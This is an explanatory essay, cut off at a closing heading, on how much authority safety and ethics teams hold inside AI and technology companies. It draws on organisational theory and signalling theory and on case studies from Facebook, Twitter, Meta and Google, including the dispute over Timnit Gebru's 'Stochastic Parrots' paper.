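# Safety and ethics teams inside AI companies: their public image and their authority

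## What these teams do and how their authority can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies employ staff to find and reduce the harm their products may do. Some study whether a future model could escape its operators' control. Others check a hiring tool for racial bias or remove scammers from a chat service. Companies point to these staff when they speak to legislators, job applicants and the public, but outsiders find it much harder to see how much the staff can decide inside the company.

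Team names vary between companies. A safety team studies or reduces harm from a company's AI models, including severe harm such as loss of control or weapons misuse. A catastrophic-risk team is a safety team that works only on large-scale harm from highly capable AI. An ethics team works on bias, fairness, privacy and the social effects of AI products, which companies often call "responsible AI" work. A trust-and-safety team writes and enforces rules against abuse on a platform. Facebook called related work "integrity".

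### Five kinds of work

Whatever a team's subject, its daily work is usually some mix of research, product review, testing, policy and enforcement.

Researchers experiment on models to find ways to detect deception, interpret a model's internal workings, or train it to follow its developers' intentions. They produce papers and techniques, and companies seldom delay a launch to wait for a paper. A research team can therefore be large and famous without affecting the release schedule.

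Product reviewers examine a planned feature before customers get it, asking who it might harm and what the engineers should change. Much of this work is persuasion. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a paper on how ethics teams affect products, describes teams that use training and documentation to explain concepts like fairness to product staff. One obstacle it lists is getting product owners and engineers to do ethics work at all.

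Before a company releases a model, testers try to make it misbehave. They measure whether it helps with hacking or weapons, and they attack its safeguards, a practice the industry calls red-teaming. Two kinds of document depend on their results. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which risks it tests for, which thresholds trigger safeguards and who decides. A system card is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published with the model.

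In these companies, "policy" can refer to the people who decide which requests a chatbot should refuse or to the people who brief governments, whose work is partly advocacy. An outsider cannot tell from the title "AI policy" which job someone has.

Trust-and-safety staff work mostly after a product is released. They handle reports of abuse, look for organised fraud and suspend accounts. This gives them power over users, but not necessarily over the company's own plans.

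### What a company gains by showing them

A safety or ethics team can be a reputational asset, meaning that it benefits the company because outsiders believe in it, whatever else the team does. The benefit varies by audience.

With regulators, the main benefit of having a safety team is protection against a charge of negligence. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that once a society expects organisations to have workplace safety rules, departments and programmes, an organisation without them looks negligent, and in the extreme case the state closes its buildings. They noted that No Smoking signs offer this protection whether or not anyone enforces them. They made a related point about economic forecasts, which let managers whose plans have failed show investors that they followed prudent procedures.

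Recruits matter because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom worry about the technology they would be building. A visible safety team gives those who worry a reason to join. Meyer and Rowan listed applicants among the people who are more willing to trust and take part in an organisation when it follows recognised procedures, such as equal opportunity programmes, though they were not writing about AI.

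Safety and ethics teams can give customers and the wider public confidence in a product they cannot inspect. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) reports the criticism that companies promote ethical principles to win customers' trust. It also reports the harsher criticism that companies shift responsibility onto designers and experts so that their own business decisions attract less scrutiny. Critics often call this "ethics washing", which *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes as promoting an image of responsible or ethical action for reputational benefit.

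### Six questions about authority

Outsiders usually learn a team's name, its leader and perhaps its size, but these aren't enough to tell what the team can make other people do. Six questions give a better idea, and anyone can ask them of any team.

1. Does the team control money and computing power? Experiments on large models need the same scarce chips that product teams want. A team that must ask for them each time depends on the goodwill of its rivals. An announced allotment (OpenAI made a public pledge of computing power to one safety team in 2023) is also not the same thing as chips that staff can use.

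2. Must others consult it? A team with an advisory role has the right to be heard on a decision that someone else makes. Timing matters here. *Principles to Practices* sets out development as a sequence that runs from the business case through design, data, building and testing to deployment and monitoring. A team that first hears of a product at the testing stage can comment on details, but the company has already chosen what to build.

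3. Can it stop a release? This means the formal right to block or delay a model or product, or to set conditions that must be met first. It is worth asking who can overrule the team, whether that person must give reasons in writing, and whether a "preview" or a limited trial counts as a release.

4. Can its members publish without permission? Nearly every company checks papers for trade secrets. The harder question is whether a manager may also refuse a paper because it makes a product look bad.

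5. Can it reach the board? A team that reports only through the executive whose launch is in dispute has no real route of appeal.

6. Does anything protect its members from dismissal? Protection might take the form of a contract, or a rule that only the board can remove the team's head. Without it, staff use every other right at their own risk. The same goes for the team as a whole, since a reorganisation can abolish it without anyone losing an argument.

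The answers can't be added up into a score, because the value of one power depends on the others. The right to stop a release probably matters most on the day of a launch, but it is of little use to a team without the computing power to test the model, or to a team whose head expects to be fired for using it. Leaders can also withdraw informal authority as informally as they granted it. Gupta (2022), in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, advised people setting up ethics teams to win over the leadership first, since leaders supply the mandate, the resources and the "air-cover". This is sensible advice, but a team that relies on a leader's support may lose its authority when that leader leaves. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study, found that ethics staff relied more on personal influence than on formal structure.

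The size of a safety team can be a misleading measure of its authority. Suppose one company has a safety team of 100 that publishes admired research after the legal department approves it, borrows computing power from the product division and may comment on any launch. Its head reports to the vice-president in charge of products. A second company has a team of five with its own testing budget. No model ships without this team's signature, and only the board can overrule the team or dismiss its head. A week before launch, both teams find that a new model gives useful help to computer criminals. The larger team writes a memorandum, the vice-president reads it, and the model ships on schedule. The smaller team withholds its signature, and the engineers spend three weeks on a repair. The larger team may well do more for the science of AI safety, and it would catch problems that five people will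 miss, but only the smaller team has the authority to stop a launch.

The two companies would usually look much alike, because when staff and executives agree, outsiders cannot tell whether the executives would have given way in a disagreement. The best evidence on all six questions therefore comes from later accounts of disputes between a team and the people running the business.

### Decoupling

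Cynicism is one possible explanation for why a company would pay for a team and then give it little authority. Meyer and Rowan offered another that doesn't assume cynicism.

Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations also adopt much of their formal structure to gain legitimacy and resources, whether or not it makes the work go better. Society comes to expect certain departments and professions in any proper organisation, so organisations add them. Earlier theories held that organisations build departments, rules and job titles to coordinate work. Those theories could not easily explain why researchers kept finding organisations whose members broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and paid little attention to the official chart.

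This creates a conflict, because the expected structures are general rules that do not fit many of the particular cases in daily work. An organisation that refused the structures would lose support. Admitting that they do not work would discredit it, and promising reform would imply that they do not work now. The stable solution is decoupling, a gap between the formal structure that outsiders see and the organisation's daily practice. The organisation keeps the department, staff do the work as the work requires, and nobody checks too closely whether the two match.

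Meyer and Rowan described a continuum of organisations. At one end are producers whose output buyers can easily judge, so efficiency often decides which of them succeed. At the other are organisations such as schools, whose output is hard to appraise and which survive because people have confidence in them. An AI company's products sit some way towards the first end, since customers notice when a model writes bad code. Its safety team sits near the other end, because harm that the team prevented is hard to appraise. Meyer and Rowan listed safety departments among the units that accountants value using outside prices, whether or not the units contribute measurably to output.

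The six questions can be used to test the theory's predictions. It predicts that companies in one industry will have similar organisation charts but quite different practices. Their goals will stay vague, and they will measure activity instead of results, as when hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, "treat, not cure, patients". An AI company would do the equivalent if it reported how many tests it ran but not how many launches those tests changed. The theory also predicts that managers will display confidence and avoid inspection. Its least obvious prediction is that outsiders will do the same. According to the theory, boards and government agencies often accept credentials at face value because that is easier and more stable than checking.

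The article proposes a theory and hypotheses for others to test, but it contains no measurements. Some evidence from employment law suggests that inspection can narrow the gap. In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin compared government compliance reviews of American employers with lawsuits against them. The reviews appeared better at producing lasting change, though the effect depended on the regulatory climate of the time.

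### Symbolic structures

Meyer and Rowan's theory does not explain when a new kind of office will appear. Lauren Edelman, a scholar of organisations and law, addressed that question in a 1992 article on how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act. Talking About Organizations' podcast episode *Organizations and Law* (2024) summarises her argument. The Act prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide for themselves what compliance meant. Ambiguous terms, rules about procedure, and weak enforcement all push organisations into this position. Employers responded by creating new offices and positions. An office that survived or avoided legal challenge gained legitimacy, and other employers copied it.

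In a second article, published in 1999, Edelman and two colleagues studied how the process continued in the courts. Employers had come to believe that internal grievance procedures would protect them from liability, even if the procedures did little to reduce discrimination. Judges sometimes came to treat such a procedure as evidence of a reasonable effort to comply, but in other cases they held the employer liable anyway.

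Where the law asks AI companies to manage risk "responsibly" without defining the word, and enforcement is weak, companies across the industry will probably create new offices with similar names. Regulators will probably also start to accept the existence of these offices as proof of compliance. The second effect is more worrying because it leaves companies with less reason to give the offices any power.

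### Costly signals

Both theories explain why outsiders might believe too much. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Spence (1973) asked when they would be right to believe, using the example of an employer who can observe an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant is.

Suppose that half of all applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the other half are worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs a less productive applicant *y* and a more productive one *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studies up to the threshold ends with 2 − *y\**, which is worse than the 1 from not studying if *y\** is above 1. A more productive applicant ends with 2 − *y\**/2, which is better than 1 if *y\** is below 2. With a threshold of 1.5, a less productive applicant would end with 0.5 by studying, and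 a more productive one would end with 1.25. Only the more productive applicants study, so the employer's belief that educated applicants are worth 2 proves correct. With a threshold of 0.5, everybody studies, and the employer can't use education to tell the two groups apart.

A costly signal is an act that gives outsiders evidence of a quality a company claims to have, because a company without that quality would find the act too expensive to imitate. The act must cost more for companies that lack the quality than for those that have it, so expense alone is not enough.

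Spence's argument also applies to safety teams, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a public reputation for care is worth $3 million per launch and a blocked launch costs $10 million. A careful company expects its safety team to block one launch in ten, so giving the team the right to block launches costs $1 million per launch on average. A careless company expects five blocked launches in ten, at an average cost of $5 million per launch, so only the careful company gains by granting the right. But if a research group costs either company $2 million per launch, both will hire one, and outsiders can't use it to tell which company is careful. By Spence's argument, the informative commitments should therefore be those that cost a careless company more than a careful one, such as giving a team the right to stop a release or publish unwelcome findings.

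Some of Spence's conditions hold only loosely for AI companies. A signal must be visible, but outsiders can rarely verify an internal veto. A careless company might also grant a veto and then dismiss whoever uses it, so the sixth question bears on the third. Spence's employers learn after hiring how productive people are and correct their beliefs, but a regulator may never learn which harms a team prevented. Spence was also writing about job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas the large AI companies deal with the same governments and the same pool of researchers year after year. They have a reputation to lose, which may keep them honest in some promises that are easy to make and gives outsiders a reason to remember the broken ones.

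### Reputation and real work

A company can profit from showing off a team that also prevents a great deal of harm, so the profit doesn't show that the team is a sham. It can even help pay for the team's work, since executives who value the company's reputation have a reason to fund the people who protect it.

Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence ceremonial structures generate is "in no way fraudulent", and that people who commit to the outward form often also commit to making things work in practice. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well or badly. An ethics reviewer with no formal power may still persuade an engineer to abandon a bad design without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

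A safety team that improves a company's reputation is a pretence only if the company also makes a false claim about the team. If a company tells a regulator that its safety team can block a launch, but its internal rules only let the team comment, the company has misled the regulator, even if the team's research is good.

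## Facebook and Twitter: integrity and ethics teams before the AI boom

Some of the most detailed evidence about disputes between safety staff and executives comes from Facebook. Frances Haugen, a product manager there, photographed internal documents before she left in 2021 and gave them to Congress and the press. Staff of the House committee that investigated the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol collected more documents, interviewed employees, and described their findings in a memo, *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023). The memo is a discussion draft, so its quotations from company files deserve more trust than its conclusions.

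### What Civic Integrity could propose

Facebook expanded its work on elections after 2016, when Russian operators had used the platform to influence American voters. By late 2020 its Civic Integrity team had roughly 300 people, according to Alex Heath, a reporter for The Information. Sources told Time that the team's leader, Samidh Chakrabarti, regularly referred to a "civic oath" as the principles behind its work.

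The team built classifiers for hate speech and voter suppression, looked for networks of accounts acting together, and developed software for the "war rooms" that Facebook opened during elections. It held a weekly two-hour launch review, which Haugen described in the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021).

For the 2020 election, the team developed 63 "break the glass" measures, which were emergency limits on the spread of harmful posts. Under one measure, Facebook demoted posts in proportion to a classifier's confidence that they broke the rules on hate speech, so 5% confidence led to a 5% demotion. Others stopped Facebook from recommending groups less than 21 days old, or limited how many people a user could invite to a group each day.

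The team could design these measures, but others decided whether to use them. According to the draft memo, the public policy team had final approval over Civic Integrity's work. Joel Kaplan, the company's highest-ranking Republican, led the policy team, so its staff judged safeguards while also having to consider how politicians would react. Some questions went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. In early 2021 Facebook was still recommending political groups after promising to stop, and documents obtained by The Markup show staff escalating the problem to be "reviewed by Mark".

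Civic Integrity won some of its arguments. Executives delayed or diluted several of the 63 measures, but Zuckerberg and other sceptics eventually accepted many of them, and people inside the company regarded the measures as a success on election day.

### Proposals that managers refused or weakened

One early dispute was about new groups. Facebook's systems took about two weeks to recognise a harmful group, and for much of 2020 organisers of a removed group could start another under the same name with a clean record. Haugen told the House January 6th Committee that she was in the review meeting where managers decided against aggressive action because it would slightly slow the growth of groups. She did not know what happened afterwards. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* lists one measure that Facebook did take, which was to stop recommending the newest groups on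 4 October, but groups could still grow by invitation. Activists who claimed that Donald Trump was being robbed of the election started the first "Stop the Steal" group on 4 November, and it gained more than 360,000 members in less than a day before Facebook took it down.

A second proposal, called "sparing sharing", reduced the reach of people who shared posts hundreds of times a day, because these users spread a disproportionate amount of misinformation. Facebook adopted it and later withdrew it. The official reason was that the measure was not "defensible", since sharing a lot is not wrong in itself. Haugen recalled that an internal report had also found that it affected conservative sources more than liberal ones.

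Political considerations also affected how existing penalties were applied. In a December 2020 internal memo on political influence over content policy, a data scientist wrote that the public policy team's input had led to exemptions from penalties for repeated misinformation for publishers considered sensitive or likely to retaliate. In the United States, the exemptions seemed to benefit conservative publishers almost exclusively. BuzzFeed News, drawing on internal documents and interviews with 14 current and former employees, likewise reported that Kaplan's team had obstructed moderation decisions and product launches.

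After the election Chakrabarti asked for a working group to study the many posts claiming that the vote was illegitimate. He later wrote, in a complaint to the personnel department, that Guy Rosen, the vice-president for integrity, had refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". Brian Fishman, who led Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, recalled no such study before 6 January. Facebook had no rule against false claims of a stolen election, so moderators had to wait for each group to break some other rule. Facebook staff reviewed 321 Stop the Steal groups in November, and the company acted against 43 of them.

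Managers also decided when the emergency measures would end. By early December the rate of violent incitement had fallen to its pre-election level, and Facebook rolled back at least 34 of the 63 measures. It switched off three of them too early by mistake, including one that froze comments in groups with high rates of hateful and violent speech. The company left all three off because the error was "not likely to be obvious" and correcting it was not "worth the risk".

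Facebook ended the limit on group invitations on 16 December, brought it back after the attack on the Capitol, and later withdrew it. In February 2021 its Growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all the emergency measures on groups. An internal assessment found that lower limits had cut accepted invitations by 16% to 29%, new memberships by 3% to 5% and daily active groups by 1% to 2%. Nobody could count the harm that the limit had prevented. The analysts found no statistically significant benefit on the measures they cared about most, though they had "anecdotal evidence" that the limit slowed dangerous groups, including Stop the Steal. Facebook decided to keep the limit for emergencies.

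### Growth, politics and reputation

Haugen and the committee's staff disagreed about why executives refused so often. Haugen told the House January 6th Committee that Facebook could have cut misinformation substantially with a single-digit loss of profit, and consistently chose the profit. The staff who wrote the draft memo blamed fear of Republican anger more than the pursuit of engagement. The evidence supports each explanation for some decisions. Growth was the stated reason in the dispute over new groups, while politics better explains the exemptions for publishers.

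Fishman gave the committee a more principled argument against acting. He said that many Stop the Steal supporters were sincere but misinformed, and that banning their claims would have silenced a huge part of the political right, including elected politicians. He still wanted the company to move faster against groups that shared members with militias.

Concern for the company's reputation could help a safety project as well as hurt it. A crisis-response document that Haugen disclosed ranked problems partly by how easily the media would discover them and how much they might damage the company's reputation. Haugen also heard in a meeting that Civic Integrity's money came from the antitrust budget, because executives feared that a second bad election could lead to the company's break-up. She had no document to support this. If it is true, the team was funded because of the same concern about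 outside opinion that limited its work.

Facebook disputed Haugen's knowledge and her selection of evidence. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, company spokeswoman Lena Pietsch said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision meeting with the most senior executives. Zuckerberg suggested that people were choosing documents to mislead, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. Both objections have some force, since Haugen often told the committee that she was guessing at what a document meant, and a leaked proposal doesn't show every reason Facebook had for refusing it. They matter less where the documents record both a decision and the reason for it, as with the three measures that Facebook left switched off.

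### The dispersal of Civic Integrity

On 2 December 2020, a month after the election, Rosen announced that Facebook would divide Civic Integrity's work among other teams. Most of the staff joined Central Integrity, a larger organisation under Rosen. Chakrabarti was on leave around that time and left the company in 2021.

Facebook told Time that it had not ended the work but had moved staff to other teams so that the whole company could share their experience. In a statement to BuzzFeed News about employees who resigned that month, a spokesman cited "massive integrity investments" over four years. The company's files support part of this explanation. Managers had planned the change for months, and Chakrabarti himself had commented on drafts. Civic Integrity also got on badly with the news feed team and with other integrity teams, so there were practical reasons to reorganise.

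In an article that Nieman Lab carried, former employees said another reason was that management had grown tired of the team's criticism. Rosen had told Chakrabarti in a performance review that to meet expectations he needed "zero drama" in his work with other teams. Chakrabarti took this as a warning against dissent, but it could also have been ordinary advice to a manager whose team had quarrelled with its colleagues.

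The change's effect on Facebook's preparations for 6 January is hard to establish. Previously, Chakrabarti would have decided when to open a crisis centre, and Haugen did not know who had that job afterwards. She pointed to a document in which staff described "an unexpected 3 weeks" of crisis work that January. But Fishman had asked for a crisis centre on 5 January, the day before the attack, and Fortune (2021) reported that Facebook kept a war room from the November election open until after the inauguration.

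Facebook's core election team had more than 300 people in 2020. By the 2022 midterms, roughly 60 people at the company, by then renamed Meta, worked primarily on elections, while others divided their time, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. Dispersing Civic Integrity also weakened Facebook's control over the story. Haugen first contacted the reporter Jeff Horwitz on the day the company dissolved the team, she recalled in a conversation that Tech Policy Press published.

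### Responsible AI at Facebook

Facebook also had an ethics team for its algorithms. The journalist Karen Hao (2021) traced the team's history in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, drawing on interviews with its leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, and with current and former staff. Facebook's communications director had invited her to look at the company's AI work, and she saw the invitation as part of an effort to repair the company's reputation.

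Quiñonero had built much of the software that predicted which posts and advertisements would hold a user's attention. In 2018, after the scandal over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data, the chief technology officer asked him to study how the company's algorithms affected society. He began with five people. They hoped to become a central office that could stop projects that broke its guidelines, but they received little money because their work did not help the company grow.

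That changed in September 2018, three weeks after Trump and other Republicans accused social networks of bias against conservatives. Zuckerberg met Quiñonero and made AI bias his first priority. The team got more money and staff, but no mandate to change the recommendation systems that rewarded inflammatory posts. Facebook denied that it was trying to protect growth or prepare for regulation. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

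The team's main tool, Fairness Flow, let engineers compare a model's accuracy across groups of users, for example to check whether a speech recogniser understood every accent equally well. The tool was useful, but product teams did not have to run it, and their pay still depended on engagement and growth. They tested each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if engagement fell too far.

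The policy team also defined fairness differently from the Responsible AI team. Suppose conservatives and liberals each post 1,000 articles, and 100 of the conservative articles and 50 of the liberal ones are false. A perfect detector would flag all the false articles and no others. Under the Responsible AI team's guidance, that result would be fair because the detector treated false articles alike, whichever group posted them. Members of Kaplan's team wanted a detector to affect conservatives no more than liberals, so this one would have to ignore 50 false conservative articles or flag 50 true liberal ones. A former researcher told Hao that the policy team had blocked a detector of medical misinformation on these grounds, and that the change the team demanded would have made the detector useless. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that there was a pattern and said press reports had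 mischaracterised similar cases.

In this episode, the policy team could block the release of a safety tool, but the ethics team could not require a fairness test. The power to stop releases does not make a company more careful if the people who hold it are trying to avoid political complaints.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. It moved most of the staff to the division building generative AI products, according to Reuters, citing The Information, and the rest to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict. The company again said that the work would continue, with spokesman Jon Carvill promising that members would still support responsible AI efforts across Meta, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. A year earlier, while cutting costs, Meta had also closed a group that looked for ethical problems in its products, as Chloe Taylor (2022) reported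 in Fortune. Moving ethics staff into a product division can involve them earlier, when a design is still easy to change, but it also puts them under managers whose job is to launch the product.

### Twitter

Twitter's trust-and-safety staff also lost arguments in 2020. They warned for months about election violence and proposed a rule against coded incitement after Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by". *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, by the committee's staff, cites a former employee's testimony that executives rejected such a policy just after the election. Only the chief executive or the chief legal officer could approve action against Trump's account. Twitter did take milder measures, limiting the spread of labelled tweets and hashtags, which it estimated cut views of them by 40% in election week.

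Twitter's machine-learning ethics team was called META, for Machine Learning, Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, a name unrelated to Facebook's later one. Its director, Rumman Chowdhury, joined in 2021 when Twitter bought her start-up. That year, Twitter researchers found that the software that cropped photographs for previews slightly favoured white people over Black people and women over men. In response, Twitter largely stopped cropping pictures automatically.

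The team's best-known publication, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* by Huszár and colleagues, came out in October 2021. When Twitter introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016, it kept a random control group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on the old timeline, which showed the newest tweets first. The researchers compared the reach of politicians' tweets among users with the ranked timeline and in the control group. A score of 0% meant equal reach, and 100% meant that ranking had doubled it.

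In all seven countries studied except Germany, ranking helped the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada the score was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. Ranking also favoured right-leaning American news sources, but the researchers found no evidence that it favoured extreme parties over moderate ones. Because users were randomly assigned, these results are much stronger evidence than a comparison of users who had chosen their own settings. The experiment does not identify the cause, which could be the algorithm, how people on each side write and respond, or both.

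Few companies would publish a finding so awkward for their main product, and the team's freedom to do so is some evidence of its independence. But that independence depended on the company's leaders. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff the following week, including nearly all of the ethics team. He said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Publishing good research did not protect the team's members, though the layoffs don't show that Musk objected to their findings, since he cut so many departments at once.

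### Meta's risk reviews in 2025 and 2026

After Meta dispersed these teams, product teams still needed approval before launch from reviewers who examined planned features for risks to privacy, children and the wider public. In May 2025 the broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still judge new and complex issues. But according to NPR, the documents showed that the company was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

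Human approval, even by an ethics officer, had not always prevented bad decisions. In August 2025 Horwitz, by then at Reuters, published details of Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called the passages erroneous and removed them.

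Lawsuits over harm to young people have made more documents public. In a brief that became public in November 2025, American school districts and other plaintiffs alleged that several Meta teams, including those for policy and well-being, had recommended making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta delayed the change because its growth staff expected to lose 1.5 million teenage users a year. Meta introduced the default in 2024. It accused the plaintiffs of relying on selected quotations.

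In a separate lawsuit, New Mexico alleged that Zuckerberg had allowed minors to use AI companions after safety staff warned that the chatbots could engage in sexual conversations. The filings became public in January 2026, and Meta again said that the state had chosen documents selectively. Lawyers on one side of a dispute picked these passages, so they are better evidence that staff objected than of how executives weighed the objection.

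### What carries over to AI companies

Growth targets are likely to create the same imbalance at an AI company. If a safeguard makes a chatbot refuse more requests, the product team can measure the drop in use within days, as Facebook's Growth team measured lost invitations. Safety staff usually have to estimate what the safeguard prevented. Unless someone decides in advance how much use the company will give up, the product team has an advantage because its number is more precise.

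Civic Integrity had its own launch review, but the final decision belonged to people whose work included keeping politicians content. An outsider who knew only about the review might have thought the team controlled launches. At an AI company, too, the final decision-maker's other duties can affect the result.

Dispersing a team is harder to judge from outside, because the same people may still be employed after the reorganisation. Even the moderator counts that European law requires large platforms to report would not show a loss of authority. When Facebook split up Civic Integrity, staff lost a leader who could argue for them as a group. A company that says the work continues could support that claim by naming who now has the old team's budget and its role in launch decisions.

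The comparison is weaker for catastrophic-risk teams. Most of the harms at Facebook and Twitter were visible in a live product. Staff could count violent groups, compare users with and without a safeguard, and switch a measure back on within hours, as Facebook did on 6 January. A team worried that a model could help someone build weapons has to argue from tests and forecasts about something that may never have happened, and executives can doubt a forecast in good faith. Waiting for better evidence may also be unsafe, because a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot take them back.

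## Google's Ethical AI team and the dismissals of 2020 and 2021

At Google, the best-documented dispute between an ethics team and management was about a research paper. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the company's Ethical AI team, which had about a dozen members. Both had left by the end of February 2021. Journalists obtained the main emails, so outsiders can follow the argument almost day by day, but it is still unclear who first decided that Google's name should not appear on the paper.

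### What Google gained from the team

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with Google's software. They warned that it would harm the company's brand and "its ability to compete for talent", AI Business (2018) reported. Google said it would not renew the contract. In June it published seven AI Principles and a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that broke international norms. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

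Google also hired known critics. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, by the journalist Simonite (2021), is the fullest account of what followed. Mitchell came from Microsoft in 2016 and formed the Ethical AI team a year later. Gebru joined her as co-leader in September 2018. Earlier that year, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini of MIT had shown that commercial software for detecting gender in photographs was nearly perfect for white men but highly inaccurate for Black women. Gebru had also signed a letter from more than 1,000 researchers asking Google to abandon Maven.

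These appointments improved Google's standing among researchers who studied the social effects of AI. The company sponsored the field's main workshop and later a full conference, which Gebru helped organise. The appointments also helped Google with the press. When Google presented its language model BERT in October 2019, a reporter asked whether it would learn sexist language. Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, replied that Google looked for such problems in every machine-learning launch, and he cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru.

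In the same year, Google announced an eight-member council of outside advisers. Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the company dissolved the council just over a week after forming it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*.

The Ethical AI team did useful work as well as improving Google's image. Its members noticed that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" for an engineer, and after one of them spoke to an engineer on the project, Google removed gendered pronouns from the feature. The team also developed Model Cards, short documents that describe when a model works well or badly. Google's cloud division adopted them.

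### What the paper argued

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, so they decided to write a paper together. It had seven authors, five of them at Google, Bloomberg reported. The paper reviewed existing research and contained no new experiments.

The published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) begins with the emissions and financial cost of training language models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cited an estimate that one especially demanding training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They argued that such emissions first harm poor communities, many of whose languages the models barely serve. The high financial cost also keeps all but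 the richest institutions out of the research.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that a larger collection of text is not necessarily more representative. OpenAI had gathered training data for its GPT-2 model by following links from Reddit, and surveys had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filters can make the data even less representative. One widely used dataset excluded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so probably lost many pages by and for gay and transgender people. The paper recommended that developers collect only as much data as they could afford to document.

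"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that language models do not understand language, because their training data contains the form of language without its meaning. On this view, a model is a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together according to probability. Readers still find meaning in fluent text, which makes it easier for extremists to use a model for propaganda and for users to miss a translation error. The paper also raised the concern that work on larger models was taking researchers' effort away from other approaches. Its claim about understanding is the most contestable part because it rests mainly on a theory of meaning, but the arguments about cost and documentation do not depend on that claim.

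### From approval to dismissal

Several managers knew about the project early. In October 2020 Dean wrote in Gebru's annual review that she should help make language software consistent with the AI Principles. She told him about the draft, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department about it.

Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October, and Google approved it a day later, according to Vice. The authors then sent it to the fairness conference that Google sponsored. About six weeks later Megan Kacholia, a vice-president two levels above Gebru, called her to a meeting at short notice. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

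Gebru asked for the reasons. Kacholia gave a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, but told him to read it aloud to her instead of sending it. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the anonymous reviewers thought that the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak. They also wrote that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Gebru sent a six-page reply and asked how she could revise the paper. On 30 November, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names.

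The next day Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to prepare her team. The second email went to an internal mailing list for women and their allies at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the text, in which she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results.

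Kacholia refused the conditions in her reply on 2 December and wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Google cut off Gebru's access to her work account while she was on holiday.

### Resignation or dismissal

Gebru announced that Google had fired her. Kacholia had told the team that she accepted Gebru's resignation, but Gebru wrote in a tweet, "I hadn't resigned" (quoted in Fabiani, 2020, *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google. Why?*). Dean told staff that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, and that the company accepted "her decision to resign". Google has kept to that account.

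The two sides agree on most of the facts. Gebru had said that she would leave if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them. But she had proposed agreeing on a later leaving date, and Google ended her employment immediately. Vice reported that Bengio knew of no resignation, and that California law treats it as a dismissal when an employer immediately ends the job of an employee who has offered a leaving date. "Fired" therefore describes what happened on 2 December better than "resigned" does.

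Gebru's motives and Google's are harder to separate from an older conflict. She and Mitchell had complained for two years about how Google's research division treated women and Black employees. Some colleagues thought Gebru was too quick to confront people. Google told Simonite that managers withheld the written feedback partly because they feared she would circulate it. Kacholia's letter also cited the email to the mailing list, so the paper was not the only reason Google gave at the time for the dismissal.

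### Dean's objections and the replies

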